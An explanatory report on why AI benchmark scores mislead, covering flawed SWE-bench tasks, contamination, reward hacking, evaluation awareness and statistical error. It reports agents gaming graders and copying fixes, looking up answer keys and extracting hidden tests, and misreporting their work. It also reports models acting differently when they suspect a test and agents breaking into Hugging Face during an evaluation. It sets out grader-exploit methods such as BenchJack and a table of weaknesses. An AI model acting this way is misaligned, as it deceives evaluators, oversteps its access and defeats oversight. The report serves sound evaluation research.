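In the six months to early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark. OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported.

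The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow because they required implementation details that a correct solution doesn't need. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide because they checked for behaviour that the description never mentioned. Another 5.1% had other faults.

A task from the pylint project shows the effect of a narrow test. The task is to make a diagram-drawing tool read the type hints in Python code. The original fix happened to add a function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports that function by name. An agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails on an import error. In a task from the sympy project, the tests are too wide. The original pull request fixed three bugs in one function, but the task description covers only one of them. Models often fixed that bug correctly and then failed the tests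 for the other two.

Three reviewers had approved each of these tasks in 2024, though any one reviewer could have excluded a task. Such faults are evidently hard to see until somebody studies how capable agents fail.

OpenAI found flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it audited, which is about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500. An agent that solved every sound task and failed every flawed one would score 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The leading score of 80.9% was less than three points below this ceiling. The ceiling is only an estimate, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks, and an agent might occasionally pass a flawed task, since OpenAI described these as "extremely difficult or impossible".

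Brand and Denain (2025), writing for the research group Epoch AI, had reached a lower figure in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* They inspected 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading agents had solved, and judged 14 invalid. At that rate, invalid tasks among all 85 would make up 6% of the benchmark. Including tasks that only one or two agents had solved raised the estimate to 10%. They settled on 5–10%, which would put the ceiling between 90% and 95%. *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI's current page on the benchmark, repeats this estimate but now carries the label "Flawed".

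The two estimates differ mainly in the share of difficult tasks that reviewers rejected, which was 35% for Brand and Denain and 59% for OpenAI. At the lower rate, 48 of OpenAI's 138 tasks would be flawed, just under 10% of the benchmark. OpenAI's figure probably deserves more weight because it rests on more reviewers and more tasks. But Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks, so outsiders can't check whether its standard was reasonable.

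### Evidence of memorised answers

OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company's reviewers considered almost impossible. One task, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. It gave GPT-5 the description, the original fix and the tests, and let it change its approach over 15 turns. One model rated how much each response revealed, and another checked whether GPT-5 had disclosed the solution.

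All three models recalled details of some tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini reproduced the substance of the description and the exact change to the code. GPT-5.2 reproduced the fix to a Django login function from a fragment of the description. Opus 4.5 named the right file and method and quoted a comment word for word. This last example is weaker evidence, because the comment was in the file until the fix deleted it, so any agent that opened the unfixed file would see it. The probe shows that some answers had leaked to these models, but OpenAI did not report how many.

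In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to count the tasks that models already knew something about. They showed each issue to a model piece by piece, withholding the code, and human experts looked for correct details the model had not yet been given. Every model they tested showed such knowledge on more than 65% of the tasks, although this could be as little as the name of the right file. On more than 18%, the model recalled part of the fix or the tests.

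To find out how much this knowledge helped, the same researchers disguised the projects by rewording the issues, renaming files and functions, reordering definitions and rewriting code near the bug without changing its behaviour. The scores of four models fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. The same changes did not lower scores on tasks created after the models' release, so they had not simply made the work harder. Some of the lost advantage may have been general familiarity with Django and similar projects, which helps people working on those projects but would not help a company whose code has never been public.

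*BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) instead removed the tasks whose fixes were probably in a model's training data and recalculated the model's score. This lowered the success rates of the ten leading entries on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11.8% of their original values, which would turn a score of 75% into about 66%. On tasks that would take a person one to four hours, the reduction was more than 20%, but the benchmark contains only about 42 of those. The fixes for most of the remaining tasks had since disappeared from the project's code, and these tasks may be harder for other reasons.

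Answers can also leak through the issue. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier manual review in which 32.67% of successful patches had their solution in the issue text or comments. Brand and Denain don't consider this a flaw, because people who report bugs often suggest a fix. It isn't contamination either, since every agent receives the same text.

Contamination also makes the ceiling harder to estimate. Suppose the leading model had passed 31 of the 82 flawed tasks, perhaps from memory. With a score of 80.9%, it would then have passed only about 373 of the 418 sound tasks, or 89%. If it had passed none of the flawed tasks, the figure would be 97%. A model can therefore score just below the fair ceiling and still fail many of the sound tasks.

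### SWE-Bench Pro and the second audit

Scale AI had designed SWE-Bench Pro to avoid these problems. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da et al., 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, with reference solutions that average 107 lines of code across four files. To limit contamination, Scale AI took the 731 public tasks from projects with copyleft licences, which restrict how companies may reuse code, and hoped that AI developers would leave such code out of their training data. It kept another 858 tasks secret and bought the code for the last 276 from start-ups.

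To limit unfair failures, people added the requirements and function names that the tests expected. Without these additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%. A drop of that size suggests that many reasonable solutions would fail without the added details, though these details may also make the tasks easier.

When OpenAI recommended the benchmark in February 2026, its contamination probe had found fewer and milder leaks than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model had reproduced a complete fix word for word. Scores on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, partly because the test conditions differed. The 23.3% matches GPT-5's score at medium effort with a spending limit of $2 per task. At high effort, GPT-5 scored 25.9% under the same limit and 41.8% in the main results.

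OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports the audit that followed. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated each one by running tests and examining failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 tasks broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 and found 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation on 8 July.

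The faults were familiar. Some tests were too strict, some task descriptions left out requirements or pointed to the wrong behaviour, and some tests let incomplete work pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions asked for one space while the hidden test expected two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail.

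| Benchmark and reviewers | Tasks judged broken | Score if all broken tasks fail and all others pass | Leading score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, Brand and Denain | 5–10% of 500 | 90–95% | 80.9% in early 2026 |
| Verified, OpenAI | 82 of 500 | 83.6% | 80.9% |
| Pro, agents and a researcher | 200 of 731 | 72.6% | 80.3% |
| Pro, engineers | 249 of 731 | 65.9% | 80.3% |

The leading score on SWE-Bench Pro, 80.3%, is higher than an agent could get by passing only the sound tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, an agent that solves all the others scores 70%. To reach 80.3%, it must also pass broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the benchmark, or about a third of all the broken ones. The minimum is 56 broken tasks passed if we use the lower count of broken tasks, and 105 if we use the higher count. The agent must have passed more than the minimum if it failed any sound task.

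There are several possible explanations:

- **Lax tests.** Tests that checked too little were the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark according to the agent-assisted review, and in 9.4% according to the engineers. Even if the agent passed every one of these tasks, they would account for only about 30 of the 56 passes, or 69 of the 105.
- **Memory.** A contaminated model may know the unstated details. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI's own announcement of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 mentioned evidence of memorisation beside its SWE-Bench Pro score, and that Anthropic reported similar signs for part of the benchmark.
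- **Copying.** CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that agents could find existing fixes from within some test environments.
- **Good guesses.** An agent can sometimes infer an unstated requirement from the surrounding code, or happen to choose the implementation that the test expects.
- **Mistakes in the audit.** The reviewers may have condemned some tasks that were fair.

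Comparing pass rates on broken and sound tasks would help decide between these explanations, but OpenAI did not publish its labels for this audit either. Scores on Scale AI's secret tasks would also help, since a model that relied on memory should do worse on them.

OpenAI had an interest in the outcome. Its coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, had scored only 31 points on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests, according to The Decoder. But the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark in June because some models were copying solutions.

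Scale AI appears not to have replied publicly to the audit. Deng and colleagues had acknowledged from the start that a correct solution might fail the original tests. Before the audit, Scale AI had also accepted in *SWE Atlas* (2026) that memorisation was a real risk for benchmarks of this kind, and had checked its new tasks for it.

### The progress that the scores recorded

In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the original SWE-bench tasks. Faulty tests can't explain the rise in scores since then, because the tests stayed largely the same. Contamination explains some of it, but probably not most. The largest reduction that Wu and colleagues found among the leading entries was 11.8%. Reducing a score of 80.9% by that proportion would still leave about 71%, more than double GPT-4o's 33.2% in 2024.

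Wu and colleagues also found that the effect of contamination shrank as models improved. Removing the suspect tasks lowered success rates by 42.5% for models from 2023 but by only 5.2% for those from 2025. They concluded that the benchmark still reflected real trends despite inflated scores.

Those trends reflected a fairly narrow ability. Nearly half the tasks come from Django, and an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of all the tasks within an hour. Brand and Denain argued that very high scores would be strong evidence that models could fix small and medium-sized problems in Python projects on their own. Such scores would not establish whether a project's maintainers would accept the fixes.

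The benchmark was most informative while scores were low. When GPT-4o failed 66.8% of the tasks in 2024, the 82 flawed tasks could account for at most a quarter of its failures. When the leading model failed only 19.1%, they could account for up to 86% of its failures. By then, a model could gain a few points by programming better or by guessing or remembering a few more function names.

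## Agents that exploit the grader or recognise the test

Some agents passed SWE-bench tasks by remembering or copying the fix. Others pass tests by *reward hacking*, or raising the score by exploiting the grading instead of doing the task. Reward hacking is easy to confuse with a grader's accidental errors, or with an agent's tendency to behave differently when it suspects a test. Each problem changes what a score means in a different way, and a remedy for one may not fix the others.

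### Accident, exploitation and recognition

A grader can make mistakes even when the agent isn't trying to exploit it. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, by ddkang, describes a case where a website dropped a label that the grader relied on, so the grader marked correct actions as wrong. The rate of such errors is fairly steady for a given agent, so the Rogan–Gladen formula can correct the score.

That correction fails when an agent exploits the grading. Suppose the shop's refund agent can write directly to the billing database. It could add a refund entry that satisfies the grader without moving any money. Even if someone has measured how often the grader catches ordinary failures, this agent can turn most of its failures into the one kind the grader misses. If it scores 80%, it may have done 80% of the tasks, or done 20% and faked another 60%. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that the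 danger is greatest for agents that can run code, because code gives them many unintended ways to complete a task.

An agent that recognises a test may not exploit the grader at all. It might process every test refund correctly, with the customer's consent, and then skip steps with real customers. Its score would accurately reflect its behaviour in the test but would lack external validity.

### The Berkeley audits

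In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published the results of an attack on eight well-known agent benchmarks. Their program solved no tasks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that it scored 100% on five benchmarks, roughly 100% on a sixth, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld. On the first five, the graders passed every failed task, so their specificity for this program was zero.

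The team then did a separate audit of ten benchmarks, described in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). They built a tool called BenchJack around a coding agent. It reads a benchmark's source code, finds where the grader handles anything the tested agent can influence, lists the flaws, and then writes and tests an exploit. The exploit has to run through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a model during a trial.

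BenchJack passed nearly every task on nine of the ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. It scored above 90% on OSWorld, where the April program had scored 73%. It scored lower only on AgentBench, whose tasks were too varied for one exploit to cover. The audit found 219 separate flaws, which the researchers sorted into eight classes.

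| Weakness | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The agent and the grader share an environment, so the agent's changes can affect the grading |
| Answers within reach | The agent can find the reference solution in its files or online |
| Execution of submitted material | The grader runs code or commands that the agent supplied |
| Instructions to a model grader | Text in the agent's answer can sway the model that grades it |
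| Weak text matching | An answer passes because it contains the expected words |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | The grader checks for something easier than the task |
| Trust in tainted results | The grader accepts test results that the agent could have altered |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has access that the task does not require |

Most flaws affected either a single task or the whole benchmark, so the number of flaws is a poor measure of the damage. For example, SWE-bench's grader runs its tests in an environment that the agent's submission can modify, and it accepts whatever results come out. This design exposed almost all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Gaps in the scoring logic were common and usually had to be exploited one task at a time. Isolation failures were less common but tended to expose every task at once.

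### From possible cheating to actual cheating

One objection to the Berkeley results is that nobody obtained a published score this way. BenchJack had read the grader's source code and aimed only to score points without doing the tasks, whereas a model in an ordinary trial has a task to do and usually hasn't seen the grader. The results show how much a score could be inflated, without measuring the inflation in any real score.

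Wang and colleagues cite a real case, IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model whose developers claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model had obtained about a quarter of its correct answers by copying fixes from the projects' history. If it could not have solved any of those tasks without copying, its score would have been about 61%.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a larger case. In June 2026 Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used a model to examine 731 trials of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. The model classified 63% of the successful trials as ones where the agent had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Without access to the fixes, the score might fall by less than 63%, because the agent might have been able to write some of them itself. But the finding makes copying a more plausible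 explanation for scores above that benchmark's fair ceiling.

Other benchmarks show much less of it. NIST searched transcripts from the 40 cybersecurity challenges in Cybench for agents that had found the answer online. It identified three cases for GPT-5, one for o3 and none for any other model.

Researchers have also measured how often models cheat when a task gives them the chance. METR first inspected o3's suspiciously high scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and found cheating. Its staff then read every run in the three affected groups of tasks and found far more examples than they had by checking high scores alone (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025). Wang and colleagues report that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated in over 30% of evaluation runs. Buntz reports a rate of 100% on some tasks where the model could see the scoring function.

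Models released in 2026 still cheated. Rogero cites a METR report in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one set of tasks. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, published tests of five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. According to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), each model cheated in between 7.8% and 14.1% of its 475 runs, and most would not admit it when asked.

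These rates don't form a trend, because the tasks and the definitions of cheating differ, and some of the figures count attempts that may have failed. They do suggest that circumstances strongly affect how often models cheat. Thaman (2026) tested 13 models in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* and found exploit rates as low as 0%. Thaman also found, as Rogero points out, that a model that behaves well on standard tasks may cheat on harder versions. This is a problem for benchmark designers, who need hard tasks to separate the best models.

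Agents' instructions and their teammates' behaviour also affect whether they cheat. In a study of teams of AI agents (Vaid, 2026), 33% of agents cheated in the first round after being told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. On a new problem with no record of earlier work, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of the others. An evaluation that lets agents read one another's work may therefore measure a habit of cheating that an agent working alone would not have shown.

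The newest models do much better on at least one test. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models, averaged over 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), adds 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates.

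So reward hacking is not an unavoidable trait of capable models, and rates measured on older models are a poor guide to new ones. I would still be careful with the lowest figures, because a model that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would average only 0.8%. There is also some evidence that one of the best performers cheats less when it knows it is being tested.

### Evaluation awareness

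*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) contrasts it with *evaluation invariance*, the degree to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is in a test. Awareness would do little harm in a fully invariant model, but it is much easier to measure than invariance.

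Evaluation awareness, where a model suspects it is being tested, is now very common in some settings. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months, according to Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026).

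Considering that a situation might be a test is not the same as believing it, or acting on it. But a figure of 96% leaves testers with hardly any trials for comparison. Let *a* be the share of trials in which a model suspects a test, *m*<sub>1</sub> its rate of misconduct in those trials, and *m*<sub>0</sub> its rate in the others. The test then records a rate of

*m* = *a*·*m*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *a*)·*m*<sub>0</sub>.

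Suppose the model misbehaves 7% of the time when it suspects a test and 34% of the time when it doesn't (*m*<sub>0</sub>). If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs (*a* = 0.96), the measured rate is about 8%. If it suspects a test in only 10% of its real work, it misbehaves there about 31% of the time. Doubling *m*<sub>0</sub> would raise the test result only to about 9%, so the result contains almost no information about the rate that matters most to users.

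*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of trials. When the prompt began with a line stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the older Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one environment, in which the temptation was obvious.

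A larger study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), found a gap in the opposite direction. It compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Success rates rose substantially when the agent was told what the evaluation measured, and fell when it was given an incorrect objective. An agent that mistakes a test of caution for a test of persistence might, for example, push past a restriction that it would respect for a real user.

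The two results conflict less than they appear to. peralice's extra line mentioned a benchmark and also revealed that it measured behaviour, so the line may have affected the result by disclosing the objective. If so, the important variable is what the model infers about the testers' aims. Testers can't simply mark down a model's score on the assumption that awareness of the test inflated it.

Developers publish little evidence about the size of the effect. cheema notes that Anthropic's own audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 found internal signs that test awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

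### Ability and conduct

Recognising a test matters less when the test measures ability than when it measures conduct. An agent can't repair a program merely by noticing that the bug comes from a benchmark, so a pass on a sound task is still evidence that it can do the work. A conduct test is supposed to show what an agent will do, such as whether it will ask for consent before issuing a refund. Most capable agents can ask, and one that recognises the test can do so during the test but not in ordinary use.

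A model that recognises a test of its ability could deliberately fail it, or could use its knowledge of the benchmark to find the answers. Anthropic observed a model looking for the answers in March 2026, when it investigated Claude Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp, a benchmark in which agents search the web for obscure facts. Rogero recounts that the model sometimes worked out which benchmark it was facing, then looked for the answer key online and tried to decode it. Anthropic documented two successful attempts and sixteen failures. Recognising the benchmark led to reward hacking, and the score lost meaning because the agent could reach the answers.

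Frequent cheating can invalidate a measurement of ability. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on METR's suite of software tasks than any public model METR had tested with that harness, and METR did not consider the results a robust measure of what the model could do.

### Isolation, hidden tests and transcripts

The most effective defence against known exploits is to isolate the grader from the agent. Wang and colleagues had a coding agent patch each benchmark and then ran BenchJack again. The patches stopped almost all of the original exploits, but BenchJack found new ones. The share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks, which already had features such as strong isolation and strict rules for reading results. After three rounds of attack and repair, fewer than 10% of the tasks in those four were exploitable, and WebArena and OSWorld had none.

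SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable after patching. The researchers concluded that such benchmarks need a redesign, because patches to the code can't separate a grader from an agent that shares its environment. Even a result of zero means only that BenchJack found no further exploits, and a more capable agent might still find some.

Isolation also has to protect the world outside the test. In July 2026 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. METR investigated and concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after an incident of its own. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists the changes it made before resuming, including tighter limits on internet access and monitoring while a test runs.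 UK AISI had allowed internet access because real attackers have it, so restricting it makes the tests less realistic.

Hidden tests stop an agent from writing a program that handles only the visible cases, as long as the tests stay hidden. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol had used its interim submissions to expose one task's hidden tests and, on another task, had extracted source code that described the expected answer. Hiding a test also doesn't make it fair, as the hidden tests of SWE-bench showed.

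Reading transcripts can reveal cheating that the score conceals, as it did for METR and NIST, but it can also mislead. When peralice skimmed trials that an automatic grader had marked as cheating, Fable 5.2's account of its work was so convincing that the grader seemed to be wrong. A closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, considers both human inspection and model judges potentially unreliable, and instead plants loopholes in the tasks and uses software to detect when an agent exploits them. This method reliably counts uses of the planted loopholes, but it doesn't detect other exploits, and a model may learn to recognise the planted ones.

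Asking agents not to cheat is easy but does little to prevent it. In a METR experiment that Rogero reproduces, a model cheated in 80% of runs under the original prompt, 80% when told not to cheat, and 95% when told to use only the methods the task's designer probably intended.

None of these measures removes evaluation awareness, though more realistic tests may reduce it. Comparing how an agent behaves in tests and in similar real cases gives a direct estimate of the difference. OpenAI has begun to track this difference, which requires records of real use that outside testers can seldom access.

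## Chance, configuration and the error in a score

Even if the shop's refund agent never cheats and its grader never makes a mistake, the agent may pass 78% of its tests on Monday and 82% on Tuesday, although nobody has changed it. Running more trials evens out this variation, but it doesn't help if the agent harness limits what the model can do or the test software loses some results. Either problem can move a score much further than chance does.

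### Why repeated runs differ

A language model writes its output in small pieces and usually chooses each piece at random from several likely candidates. These choices determine an agent's actions, so a small early difference can lead the agent to act differently in two trials of the same task. In one trial it might search for an order by its number and find it, while in another it searches by the customer's name and finds two orders. Simulated customers add variation because they are language models too, and websites sometimes load slowly or fail.

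The model may also have changed between runs. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports that some providers replaced a model without notice while keeping its name, and that resellers could serve differently compressed versions of the same model.

The *standard error* measures how far a score typically lies from the agent's true success rate. If the agent tries each of *n* unrelated tasks once and its true success rate is *p*, the standard error is

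√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

About 95% of scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. When the true rate is 80%, this margin is about 3.5 percentage points with 500 tasks and about 11 points with 50. A shop that tests an agent on 50 refunds and sees a score of 80% knows only that the true rate is probably between 69% and 91%. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks.

The standard error formula is unreliable for scores near 0% and 100%. It gives an agent that passes 50 tasks out of 50 a standard error of zero, yet an agent with a true success rate of 95% would get the same score about once in 13 attempts. The Wilson interval works better in such cases, and here it gives a range of 93% to 100%.

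When two agents take separate sets of tasks, the gap between their scores is less certain than either score. Suppose agent A passes 410 of 500 tasks and agent B passes 395 of a different 500. The gap is three points, but its margin of error is about 4.9 points, so chance could easily explain it. Agents usually take the same tasks, however, and then only the tasks on which their results differ affect the gap. If A passed 25 tasks that B failed, and B passed 10 that A failed, the margin shrinks to 2.3 points and A's lead is probably real. If those numbers were 55 and 40, the margin would be 3.8 points and the lead could be luck. The overall scores are the same in both cases, so a reader needs the results for each task to tell them apart.

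### Related tasks and repeated trials

Many benchmark tasks are related because they share a website, a policy or a codebase. An agent that misunderstands a shop's time limit for returns will fail every task that depends on it. If tasks come in groups of *m*, with a correlation of *ρ* between results in the same group, the square of the standard error grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. For 500 tasks in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7. The margin at *p* = 0.8 then rises from 3.5 to 6.7 points, the same as for about 135 unrelated tasks.

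The effect can also be mild. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested models on easy questions in groups of four close variants. Among the top twelve models, the correlation within groups was 0.09 to 0.20, which by the formula widens the margin by 13% to 26%. The researchers accounted for this correlation by resampling whole groups instead of single questions when they calculated their margins.

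How much the grouping matters depends on the claim. The many Django tasks in SWE-bench Verified are a large sample for measuring how well an agent repairs Django, but they cover only one project if the claim is about Python projects in general.

Repeated trials of one task are even more closely related, so five trials of 100 tasks reveal less than one trial of 500. Let *V* be the variance of the agent's success rate from task to task, and let *W* be the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the tasks. With *k* trials of each of *n* tasks, the standard error is

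√((*V* + *W*/*k*)/*n*).

Suppose an agent always succeeds on half of 100 tasks and succeeds half the time on the rest. Then *V* is 0.0625 and *W* is 0.125. The margin of error is 8.5 points with one trial per task and 5.8 with five. More trials can't bring it below 4.9, because they reduce the error from chance variation between runs but not the error from the developers' choice of tasks. Running one trial on each of 500 such tasks would reduce the margin to 3.8. A team that cares only about the original 100 tasks can ignore *V*.

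### pass@k and pass^k

Repeated trials also show whether an agent can do a task at all and whether it can do so every time. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* trials succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all *k* succeed. If every trial has the same chance *p* of success,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> and pass^k = *p*<sup>*k*</sup>.

For an agent that succeeds 75% of the time, three trials give a pass@3 of 1 − 0.25<sup>3</sup>, or 98%, and a pass^3 of 0.75<sup>3</sup>, or 42%. Pass@3 suits work where someone can pick out the successful attempt, as a programmer can with reliable tests. Anthropic recommends pass^3 for agents that serve customers, who expect every attempt to work.

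The figure of 42% assumes that the agent has a 75% chance on every task. An average of 75% can also arise in other ways:

| How the agent succeeds | Average | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of the time on every task | 75% | 98% | 42% |
| Always on half the tasks, half the time on the others | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Always on three quarters of the tasks, never on the others | 75% | 75% | 75% |

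In the second row, pass^3 is the average of 1 and 0.5<sup>3</sup>, which is 56%. An average score is therefore not enough to calculate pass^k. Claude Opus 5 averaged 66.5% in the tests by Li and colleagues. If its chance of passing a trial had been 66.5% on every task, it would have passed all 20 trials on about 0.03% of tasks. It did so on 47.5%, so its failures were heavily concentrated in particular tasks.

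Testers have to estimate pass^k from a limited number of trials. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* trials of a task, the estimate is the share of possible sets of *k* trials, drawn from those *n*, that contain only successes. With five successes in six trials, there are 15 ways to choose four trials, and 5 of them leave out the failure, so pass^4 is estimated at 33%. Raising 5/6 to the fourth power would give 48%. That shortcut overstates consistency on average, because overestimating the success rate by chance raises the result more than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

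### Consistency on easy questions

Kelly and colleagues at Google used pass^k to study how often leading models fail at tasks most people find easy. Their benchmark, Humanity's First Exam, has 544 questions in 136 groups, each with an original question and three variants that change details such as names, order or layout. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers chose originals that at least one model had got wrong, and kept a group only if at least three of four people had solved the original.

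Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The five best were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Their calculated chance of answering all four variants correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in a row, averaged 86% and ranged from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points when all 16 answers had to be right.

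Randomness caused only part of the shortfall. Across the models, roughly half of it came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right. Different models also tended to get the same wording wrong. In 83 of the 122 groups that at least two models failed, one of the four questions accounted for at least half of the wrong answers. Some variants were evidently harder for models than the researchers had intended.

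The human testers answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but each person tried a question only once, so the exam doesn't show that people would be more consistent. The failure rates are likely to be higher than on everyday questions because the researchers selected questions that models had got wrong.

The results also do not carry over directly to agents, because the models answered in a single turn without tools. Agents can notice a mistake and try again, so multiplying the success rates of single steps can understate how often they complete a long task. By that calculation, an agent that needed 20 steps in a row and got each one right 98% of the time would finish only 67% of its tasks. On two of the benchmarks that Kapoor and colleagues studied, agents almost always made at least one failed tool call, even when they completed the task.

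### The model and its harness

ARC-AGI-3 places an agent in unfamiliar puzzle games, where it must work out the rules and the goal. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the benchmark's organisers as saying that it scored 70.3% on the standard set-up. Both scores measure the model together with its set-up.

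ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference for the previous version of the model. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The adapted harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work. The organisers also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts.

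| Reasoning effort | Score, standard | Score, adapted | Cost, standard | Cost, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

On the standard harness, reducing the effort from maximum to medium lowered the score by 24 points and nearly doubled the bill, because the model needed more moves to solve a game. On the adapted harness, it made almost no difference. The model still scored 96.7% there with reasoning effort set to none, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Whether more reasoning helps may therefore depend on the harness.

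News reports compared GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW, a technology news site, acknowledges that its own coverage did so without mentioning that Sol had used the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement, but one of about 55 points rather than 92.

OpenAI had already demonstrated the effect in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher when it retained its reasoning and condensed long conversations. The Decoder reports that the model reached 38.3%, but OpenAI used the public tasks, so the result is not directly comparable with the official 7.8%.

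François Chollet, who devised the benchmark, accepts such settings if the provider did not develop them for the test and offers them to all its users. He thinks this may put providers on unequal terms, but considers that acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". This seems right for a company choosing an agent, since it would use the best settings available. A researcher comparing models has more reason to hold the harness constant, though a shared harness may still favour some models. Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better with one web-browsing harness and OpenAI models with another, and on CORE-Bench, Claude Code helped Opus 4.5 but not Opus 4.1.

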